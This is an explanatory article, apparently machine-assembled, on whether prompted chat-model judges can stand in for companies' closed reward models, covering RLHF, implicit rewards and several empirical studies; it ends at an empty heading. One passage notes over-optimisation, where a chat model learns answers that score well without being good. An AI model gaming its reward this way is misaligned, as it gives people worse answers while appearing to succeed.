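# Prompted language models as stand-ins for closed reward models

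## What reward models and prompted judges are, and why one is used for the other

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like that answer compared with others. AI companies use these numbers to train chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, users will probably get more of them.

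Outside researchers have good reason to study the reward models behind widely used products, but they mostly can't, because companies typically give outsiders no way to query them. A reward model that outsiders can't query is a *closed reward model*. The usual workaround is to show a finished chat model two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A chat model used this way is a *prompted judge*. When a researcher treats its choice as evidence of which answer a closed reward model would score higher, the judge is also a *stand-in*. Even an excellent judge may be a poor stand-in, because the closed reward model may not score the better answer higher.

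### RLHF in three steps

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Lambert (2026) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model they have already tuned to answer questions, and have people rank several answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and each pair is a data point that records which answer ranked higher.

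Next, the developers fit the reward model to these pairs. It is usually a copy of the tuned language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is

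$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over those choices. This pair contributes 0.37 to the average if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice affects the scores more.

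The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 69%. A single reward score is therefore uninformative by itself, and a reward model's "preference" is always between two answers to the same prompt.

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, though, and a chat model under enough pressure ends up with answers that score well without being good. Lambert's textbook calls this over-optimisation. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

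$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chat model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for their answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. A larger $\beta$ keeps the chat model closer to the frozen copy, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

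So even in the textbook case, a finished chat model is a compromise between what its reward model scores highly and what the earlier model would have written. Commercial training is more complicated. Lambert notes that leading models now go through many rounds of training, that some recipes train specialised models and then merge them, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Many recipes also include a stage in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. There may well have been several reward models behind Claude or GPT, so referring to "the" reward model is a simplification.

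### The prompted judge

A prompted judge needs no training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied such judges systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and Lambert's textbook still reprints their prompt as its example. The prompt tells the model to judge two assistants' answers impartially, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It asks for a short written comparison before the verdict and tells the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question and the two answers follow, each between labelled markers. The model returns a paragraph of explanation and a letter, which is A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

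Other set-ups require less output from the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select comparisons for preference training, limits its GPT-5-family judges' output to a single field containing 0 or 1.

The wording of the prompt matters more for a stand-in than for an ordinary judge. A reward model of the kind described above learns its preferences from comparison data and receives no instruction to ignore length. A judge told to ignore length is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a company's reward model favors long answers.

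Zheng and colleagues also showed why researchers run each pair in both orders. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first 75% of the time. These judges date from 2023 and near-identical answers are hard to compare, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current judges, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. The conservative version counts a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and records a tie otherwise. Another version judges each pair once, in a random order, and relies on the errors cancelling over many pairs.

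A standard reward model can't have this problem, because it never sees the two answers together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference. A reward model takes a question $Q$ and one answer $R$ and returns a real number, $W_{RM}(Q, R) \to s$. A judge takes the question and both answers and returns one bit, $W_{EVAL}(Q, R_1, R_2) \to \{0, 1\}$. Picking the higher of two scores always gives a verdict, so reward models and judges can be compared on the same pairs. But the scores can't be recovered from a verdict, because it omits the size of the gap, and a 51% preference and a 99% preference give the same result. A judge can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

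One can ask the judge for a score instead. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade single answers out of ten, but warned that grades may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. They used the grades to pick a winner or declare a tie for each pair of answers, then compared the results with GPT-4's direct choices on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. The two methods agreed on 95 to 97% of the pairs where both named a winner. Agreement fell to 70% when ties were included, because the methods often differed on which pairs were ties.

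Convenience is a large part of why people use a prompted judge in place of a reward model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites using recorded interactions with them, uses both. An off-the-shelf model offers frontier ability without custom training, which many researchers lack the data and computing power to do. A reward model trained on enough data from the same domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. Convenience is a sound reason to use a prompted judge to get judgements, but it is not evidence that the judge resembles any particular company's reward model.

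The distinction between reward models and prompted judges has also become less clear. Lambert describes developers who use a language model's written judgements directly as the training reward (he calls these models generative reward models) or as a source of preference data. He adds that such models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models.

### What outsiders can reach

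Anyone can query the chat models through an API (a programming interface), usually for a fee based on use. Researchers can also download the weights of open reward models and run them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses three from the model-sharing site Hugging Face: an OpenAssistant model as a weak scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2 as a strong one, and Beaver as one tuned for safety. It lists them in the same table as the GPT-5 judges, as alternatives for the same role. *RewardBench* (2024) provides a public test and leaderboard for reward models, built from prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. It also covers models that have only an implicit reward, which is calculated from how much training changed the probability of an answer.

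In a spring 2023 essay on his site Interconnects, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query one of its own reward models through an API. He described the reward model as the one part of the RLHF pipeline to which outsiders had never had substantive access. He could only guess at why. Perhaps the companies thought no one would use it, or feared that rivals would use it to copy their models. He thought a reward model carried less commercial risk than a base model, since people were already using GPT-4 and Claude to produce training data and rank answers. One argument against full release is that a less careful developer could train too hard against a published reward model and ship something worse than the original product. Limited access for researchers would mostly avoid that.

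Outside testing has grown since then, but the published descriptions of it are about the language models. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations since the launch of GPT-4, and it describes tests on early model checkpoints. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the highest level of technical access OpenAI gave outside evaluators consisted of the ordinary API, the API with safety filters off, and a "helpful-only" or base model without the training against harmful answers. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several frontier companies have voluntarily let third parties test their models before deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best of these assessments lack features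 that are standard in more established industries, and it calls for secure access to non-public information.

Researchers without a company's cooperation therefore query its chat model instead of its reward model. Some leading developer may since have opened a reward model to researchers, or shown one to an auditor in confidence.

### Three things a verdict may measure

Bharadwaj and colleagues give two example answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One states that research shows multiple benefits. The other tells the user how right they are to ask, and how well exercise fits with what their insightful question suggests. Suppose a prompted judge picks the flattering answer.

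The verdict might show that the closed reward model behind this judge rewards flattery, that people like flattery and the judge predicts their preferences well, or only that this judge leans towards flattery when given this prompt.

The judge's own preference is the only one of these that the verdict measures directly. *JudgeProfile* (2026) calls this preference *subjectivity*. The study models how a judge weights its assessments of an answer's separate attributes, and it tries to steer the judge by changing those weights. The model is deliberately simple. A single set of weights can't represent a judge that weights attributes differently for different questions, and full fine-tuning did better than reweighting on three of the four judges studied. But the study measures the weights for each judge without assuming where they came from.

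The judge's verdict shows what people prefer only if the judge predicts people well. Researchers have tested this by asking people, and Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time. But it matters which people researchers ask. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher reward score to mean that the raters who produced the comparison data would be more likely to prefer the answer. A reward model could therefore predict those raters perfectly and still be wrong about what the public prefers.

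Using a chat model's verdict to infer a closed reward model's preferences requires a different premise, the inheritance assumption, which holds that a chat model trained against a reward model will show that reward model's preferences when asked to judge. Zheng and colleagues' paper makes an early, related claim that chat models are often trained with RLHF and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". That claim is about alignment with people's preferences and leaves the reward model's role unexamined. A closed reward model may not track what people say they prefer. In his 2023 essay, Lambert expected companies to start feeding user behaviour into reward models, such as closing the tab mid-answer or clicking to regenerate, and argued that a model built on such signals would no longer be a model of preferences.

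Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the preferences of prompted judges, people and some reward models separately. They ran four open reward models and three proprietary judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. They also collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The experiment does not include the reward models that helped train GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, because outsiders have no access to them.

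### Agreement rate and chance

Most of the evidence on these questions is an agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which two judges, human or machine, pick the same answer. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would agree by chance, which is 33% if they choose at random among A, B and a tie, and 50% if ties are excluded. Excluding ties also changes which pairs are counted. In the comparison of GPT-4's grades with its direct choices, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers removed about four in ten pairs, presumably the hardest ones.

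The 50% figure also assumes that choices are balanced. Suppose two judges each pick the longer answer 80% of the time and are otherwise unrelated. They will both pick the longer answer in 64% of pairs and the shorter one in 4%, so they will agree on 68% of pairs even though they share only a preference for longer answers. Randomising the order of the answers does not reduce this agreement. The risk is greatest with counterfactual pairs, where one version has more of the feature by design.

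A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show how well it can stand in for a closed reward model, even if the reward model agrees with people equally often. If each matches people on 80% of pairs, with ties excluded, they agree with each other on every pair when they make the same errors, but on only 60% when they have no errors in common. Their agreement can also fall anywhere in between.

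## Three views of what a prompted judge can stand for

Researchers who use a prompted judge have to decide what it represents. Some treat it as the closest available stand-in for a closed reward model. Others treat it as a cheap substitute for human raters and use it to find a reward model's mistakes. A third group avoids the question by studying open reward models instead, whose scores they can read directly.

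What a result means depends on what the prompted judge stands for. Suppose GPT-4o picks a plain answer over a flattering one, and an open reward model scores the flattering one higher. If GPT-4o stands for OpenAI's reward model, the result shows that the closed and open reward models differ, but if it stands for people, the result shows a fault in the open one.

### The case for the judge as a closed reward model

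If a reward model consistently scores cautious answers above blunt ones, RLHF shifts the chat model towards caution. The chat model's parameters therefore retain some trace of the reward model's preferences, and the chat model uses those same parameters when it judges. It would be a little odd if the model consistently marked down the style of answer it was trained to give.

An outsider who wants to know what Anthropic rewarded can query Claude, which was trained on those rewards. A reward model that someone else built on public data has no such connection to Claude. On this view, imperfect evidence of what Anthropic rewarded is more useful than a precise measurement of what another reward model rewards.

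The third argument is that developers themselves use prompted models to produce the reward. Lambert adds that AI companies train the leading language models extensively as judges, because they need judges for their own operations and their customers use them heavily. If so, a prompted judge is close to a tool the developer uses.

A developer could train a chat model to judge by rewarding verdicts that match human labels. Its verdicts would then reflect those labels, whatever the reward model for its ordinary answers scored highly. The better a developer trains its model as a judge, the less reason there is to assume that the model's judgements are a by-product of RLHF.

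### How developers use prompted models as the reward

According to Lambert, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for Claude, is the earliest documented large-scale case. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. In one part of the method, a model repeatedly revises its answers to fit principles from the list, and the developers fine-tune on the results. In the other, a model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B, and chooses the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. These choices replace human comparisons, and RLHF then proceeds as usual.

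In Constitutional AI, the reward model learns to predict the prompted judge's choices. With a generative reward model, the judge's own verdict or grade is the training signal, so no separate model has to learn to predict it.

Grading against rubrics is a newer version that grew in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for ways to apply reinforcement learning to questions without checkable answers. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are "hard rules", such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and the rest are looser principles, such as clarity and engaging language. Another of his examples is a prompt for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question and give the positive ones weights from 1 to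 5.

Much of the appeal of prompted judges is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

It is harder to say how common the practice is among closed models. According to Lambert, Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI and to update the constitution. NVIDIA has mixed human comparisons with language-model feedback for several of its Nemotron models. OpenAI trained o1 with a related method, deliberative alignment, in which the model refers to written safety policies. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in the research literature, but warns that industry practice is more opaque and that companies often regard their human data as a major advantage. This is good evidence that prompted models contribute to the reward at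 some leading developers, but it doesn't establish what share of the reward behind any current GPT, Claude or Gemini model comes from them.

Even where a developer uses a prompted judge, an outsider's judge may grade answers differently because its instructions differ. Under the museum rubric, an answer with six artefacts breaks a hard rule, however interesting the sixth is. A judge told only to pick the better answer might well choose the longer list. The developer may also grade with a different model, perhaps an older or more specialised one. Published documents help somewhat. An outsider could put OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, into a judge's prompt, but would still have to guess how OpenAI turns that document into grades, if it does so at all.

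### GPT-4o as a sixth reward model

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) put a prompted judge and open reward models in the same category in *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how chat models should refuse requests. (This is not the Zheng who led the MT-Bench paper.) They wrote neutral-looking requests and gave each one a harmless and a harmful motive. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people.

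The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States to act out these motives and rate ready-made responses on seven-point scales. Each person rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Four of the eight answered the request in full. The other four were different kinds of refusal: a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and "partial compliance", which gives vague, general information without openly declining.

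People liked full answers best, even when they were acting out a harmful motive. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best. The table gives the estimated drop in points from a full answer for each kind of refusal.

| Kind of refusal | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 |
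| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 |

Zheng, Hu and colleagues then asked whether reward models share this ranking. They took five open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and added GPT-4o, which they prompted to grade each response from −3 to 3. In the abstract, they count GPT-4o among the "6 reward models". Because the six use different scales, the researchers standardised the scores within each model. Each model scored all five types of response to the researchers' own requests and to 440 requests from CASE-Bench that look harmful on the surface. The responses were scored with no stated motive, with a harmless motive and with a harmful one.

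The evaluators often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was harmful. The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue the kind of refusal people prefer.

However, the paper also reports that, on the harmless-looking requests, the models moved away from both full and partial compliance when the motive became harmful, so partial compliance must have done reasonably well in some of the harmless cases. The evaluators also disagreed. On CASE-Bench, two of the open reward models ranked a full answer first whatever the motive was, while the others ranked it lower. An average over reward models therefore depends a good deal on which ones the researchers included.

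GPT-4o was also given a different task from the open reward models. It was prompted to grade how appropriate and helpful the response was and how well it balanced safety with usefulness, and to reserve the top grade for a perfect balance. The open models received only the text to be scored. If GPT-4o gave partial compliance lower grades, the safety instruction could be the reason, and a different instruction might have produced a different ranking.

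On a modest reading, which assumes very little, GPT-4o counts as a reward model because anyone can use its grades as a training signal. A developer who planned to train with these grades would want to know that they conflict with users' ratings, and that finding doesn't depend on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

But Zheng, Hu and colleagues also use the result to explain how existing chat models behave. They examined nine, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. They suggest that this is partly because the reward signals in training push models away from it. For the closed models among the nine, that explanation requires the six evaluators to resemble the rewards that OpenAI and Anthropic actually used. GPT-4o's grades support it only if GPT-4o inherited its judgements from its own reward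 model. The part of the paper on reward models gives no reason for including GPT-4o as an evaluator, so the explanation relies partly on an unstated assumption of inheritance.

Partial compliance might also be rare because the developer trained the model on many examples of clear refusals before RLHF, or because the developer prefers open refusals on principle, since a vague answer hides that the model is withholding something. In the first case, the reward model might neither favor nor penalize partial compliance.

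### The case for the judge as a substitute for people

A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer, so finding its faults requires knowing what people prefer. Human votes can supply this information, but a broad search for faults may need a lot of them. At Lambert's prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least \$100,000 from people and less than \$1,000 from a model. A researcher can use a prompted judge to search widely and then ask people about the most suspicious cases.

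Researchers who use a judge this way don't need it to have any connection to a closed reward model, and they should prefer that it has none. If a judge has inherited a reward model's bias toward long answers, it will rate the same long answers highly and the fault won't show up. If the inheritance assumption holds, GPT-4o is a better stand-in for OpenAI's reward model but a worse tool for finding any faults the two share.

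*Let Them Down Easy!* also has an example of this second use. Before the user study, GPT-4o checked whether each stated motive came across as harmless or harmful. Six people then labelled the same motives, and the researchers kept only the cases in which at least five of them agreed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o later graded the refusals too, but its grades were among the results that the human ratings cast doubt on.

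The main objection is that a judge's errors can be consistent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but bias doesn't. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two answers 50% of the time, and both the judge and a reward model choose it 70% of the time. Comparing the reward model with the judge would show no difference, even though both favor flattery more than people do. If a second reward model matched people exactly at 50%, the same comparison would wrongly suggest that it chose flattering answers 20 points too rarely. Testing more pairs would not correct these errors, but it would make the researcher more confident in the results.

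Without Bharadwaj and colleagues' human votes on counterfactual pairs, we could not tell which of the two models had the fault.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well a written prompt conveys what people want, using choices between lotteries. Its 267 participants each made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. Predictions from only two choices were as accurate as those from the instructions. AI-written instructions did about as well as the full set of choices, so the weakness lay mainly in how people put their preferences into words.

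A standard reward model learns from choices, while a prompted judge usually works from a description. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that a short prompt captures the preferences that raters' choices reveal. The evidence is weak here because the gap was only three points and lotteries are very different from chat answers. The experiment also asked Claude to predict particular individuals, whereas a judge normally has to predict what people prefer on average.

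### The case for open reward models

Researchers who prefer open reward models argue that a finished chat model is a poor tool for studying rewards. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model both constrain the chat model. They tried reading preferences from the probabilities that fine-tuned chat models gave to possible next words, and mostly got common openings such as "The" and "A", though they note that other prompts might have worked better. A reward model scores any answer, including answers that no chat model would write.

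They used this to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with ten open reward models of between 2 and 27 billion parameters. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and is the unit in which language models process text. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 possible tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

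The models gave quite different answers. One small model put "LOVE" at the top and terms for violence and slurs at the bottom. Another from the same developer put "freedom" ahead of "love", and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful answers, because such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples. The exhaustive search found this bias without a hypothesis, whereas a researcher with a prompted judge could test for it only after thinking of it.

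Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ averaged 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. If we ignore ties, the agreement rate is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs as people did, while two reward models agreed on about 78%.

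Some of the gap between models and people probably comes from the set-up. The website's visitors are volunteers who see pictures and may answer according to personal taste. They ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th. The set-up is harder to use as an explanation for the gap on "Black people", which visitors ranked about 200th and the models ranked about 6,600th on average.

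The disagreement among the reward models matters more for the question of stand-ins. All are open models that do well on the same leaderboard, yet two of them order more than a fifth of the pairs differently. Treating one open reward model as typical would therefore be risky, even for conclusions about other open models.

The study also found that reward models with the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for leaderboard position. The effect was small, and in the regression with all four factors it missed the 5% threshold for significance, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, the judge would have another connection to the closed reward model, because a chat model and a reward model that start from the same language model might share preferences even if RLHF passed nothing from one to the other.

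Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used open reward models to ask whose opinions they favour. Tests of chat models often run into refusals and invalid answers. Elle avoided both by having seven open reward models score every option in multiple-choice opinion surveys. She converted each model's scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of different social groups. For a set of questions $Q$ with ordered options, the measure of alignment is

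$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_M(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right).$$

Here $D_M$ is the model's distribution over the options, $D_G$ is the group's, and $N_q$ is the number of options. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has three options, the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Then 30% of the probability has to move two steps, so $W$ is 0.6 and the alignment is $1 - 0.6/2 = 0.7$.

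The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was fairly stable across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of income groups was very consistent across models (0.91), while the order of US citizenship groups had almost no correlation (0.05).

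Elle interprets the stable order as a shared social bias, but part of it may come from reward models whose scores differ only slightly between options. Such a model produces nearly equal probabilities, which are closer to the answers of groups whose members vary widely in their answers than to those of groups that mostly agree. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without favouring anyone's opinions. This could also help explain why groups with more extreme political views tended to rank low.

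Her further claim that any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same chat model is too strong. The size of a score difference also matters in the RLHF objective, because it affects whether the gain in score outweighs the penalty for drifting from the starting model. So an open reward model could rank every answer as a closed one does and still lead to a different chat model.

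Elle's last experiment found a difference between these reward models and prompted judges. She put descriptions of a social group before the questions, in three formats, to see whether the reward models would move towards that group's opinions. They hardly did, and most of them aligned better without the description. Prompted judges are designed to follow instructions, and a researcher can change their verdicts by rewriting the prompt. Reward models do respond to some context, though. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' study, most of them changed their scores considerably when a request came with a harmful motive. The results may differ because a harmful motive changes which answer is good, while a persona changes whose opinions the model is supposed to reflect, but the two studies also used different reward models.

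### Whether open models resemble closed ones

All of this may reveal nothing about the reward models behind GPT, Claude or Gemini. Christian and colleagues write that no major company or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model. That is fair to say of the leading commercial developers but slightly overstated for nonprofits, since the Tülu reward model in the refusal study comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Elle tested models that her university's hardware could run, and collected most of her data in the third quarter of 2024. Closed reward models may be much larger, and their developers train them on private comparisons made by raters who follow the developers' own guidelines.

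Agreement among open models also doesn't show that a closed reward model would agree with them. In the token study, leaderboard position was by far the best predictor of how similarly two models ranked tokens. Models that do well on the same public test may resemble one another because of that test, or because of the public data that helps with it, and a closed reward model may not have been influenced by either.

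A feature shared by many open models, from different developers and base models, seems more likely to appear in closed ones as well, but few of the features are as common as they first look. In the token study, all ten models gave more frequent words higher scores when the question asked for the "best" thing ever. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models. It remained significant in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

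Open reward models are better than a prompted judge for learning how reward models can go wrong and for testing methods that might later work on closed ones. They are much weaker evidence about a particular company's product. The judge is at least causally connected to the relevant training run, but the strength of that connection is unknown, so it doesn't justify much confidence.

### The facts in dispute

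Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Whether the judge can serve as a stand-in depends on whether RLHF changes how a model judges as well as how it writes, and on how often the judge's choices match those of the reward model that trained it. Anyone with an open reward model and enough computing power can test both by training a chat model against it.

The case for using the judge as a substitute for people depends on how well it agrees with them on the features where reward models go wrong. A high average agreement rate could hide a bias that the judge and the reward model share. Shared training data makes such a bias more likely, especially if models related to the judge wrote or labelled the answers.

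The relevance of open reward models depends on how much reward models differ between developers. Evidence from open models can only suggest how much developers' reward models differ, how much of a closed model's reward comes from prompted judges, and what instructions those judges receive. Outsiders would need the developers' cooperation to find out.

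## Whether training passes the reward model's preferences on to the chat model's judgements

RLHF trains a chat model to write answers, and the inheritance assumption requires that this training also change how the model judges them. This is plausible because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks, but the RLHF objective doesn't guarantee it.

### The implicit reward

The objective does guarantee something about the chat model's probabilities. For a single prompt $x$, it is a sum over all possible answers:

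$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To find the best possible $\pi$, take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

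$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ into the sum gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is fixed, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

A perfectly trained chat model therefore retains its reward model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The scores retained in the chat model are called its implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses the same formula to train a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formula in this form.

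This is probably the best theoretical argument for inheritance, but it is of little use to an outsider. Calculating the difference between two answers' rewards requires the trained model's probability for each complete answer, the starting model's probability for the same answers, and $\beta$ to set the scale. Someone who studies GPT or Claude through an ordinary API doesn't have the starting model, which is the checkpoint from just before RLHF. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training doesn't.

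An implicit reward calculated from the wrong starting checkpoint can also look sensible without describing any actual reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that, under mild conditions, one can calculate an implicit reward between any two language models. They calculated the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2, using a version of the formula that gives less weight to tokens neither model would produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest. Meta didn't make Llama by training Gemma, so no reward model corresponds to these scores.

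### A worked example

Suppose RLHF changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Before | After | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | −60 | −57 | +3 | 0.3 |
| Answer 2 | −50 | −49 | +1 | 0.1 |

The implicit reward is 0.2 higher for answer 1 than for answer 2, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 55% preference for answer 1. But the trained model is still about 3,000 times more likely to produce answer 2 than answer 1 (a difference of 8 in natural log probability). Before training, it was about 22,000 times more likely to do so.

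So answer 1 has the higher reward, but the trained model still gives answer 2 a higher probability, even though nothing has gone wrong in training. For the two answers to be equally likely at the optimum, the reward gap would have to be 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% preference for answer 1. With a smaller gap, answer 2 remains more likely because the starting model gave it a much higher probability.

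A prompted verdict is a third quantity. If $J(x, y_1, y_2)$ is a judging prompt that contains the question and both answers, the verdict depends on

$$\pi(\text{“A”} \mid J(x, y_1, y_2)),$$

the probability of a letter after a different prompt. Neither column of log-probabilities in the table determines it. The trained model could answer A or B, and the derivation above would still hold.

Developers may include requests to compare answers among the prompts for RLHF, but even that wouldn't necessarily pass the reward model's preferences on to the chat model's judgements. The reward model would score the chat model's comparison as a piece of writing. It might give a high score to a clear, well-argued comparison that picks answer 2, even though it scores answer 1 higher when it sees the two answers separately.

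### How little preference training changes rankings

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether preference-trained models give higher probabilities to the answers people preferred. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets and measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most models scored below 60%.

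On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four chat models with about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, scored between 40% and 42%. The scores were low partly because preferred answers are usually longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53–54%, still close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also estimated the scores that perfect training on accurate human preferences would have achieved. The models fell short of the median estimates by 19 to 59 percentage points.

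The starting model explains much of the shortfall. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the model did best on held-out data. Training mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. DPO's loss can fall without a pair switching order. In the worked example, it falls from 0.69 to 0.60, but it would have to reach 0.31 before answer 1 became as likely as answer 2.

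This rules out the simplest argument for inheritance, that training a model on a set of preferences must make it assign higher probability to the preferred answers. It is much weaker evidence about prompted judgements. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the implicit reward or a prompted verdict, and it is computed against human labels, which may differ from the reward model's scores. Chen and colleagues warn that poor rankings could cause harmful feedback loops when language models judge one another's answers. That would follow only if a model's verdicts correlate with these probabilities, which their experiments don't test. A model could easily rank answers badly by probability and still judge them well when asked.

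### Judging and writing can differ

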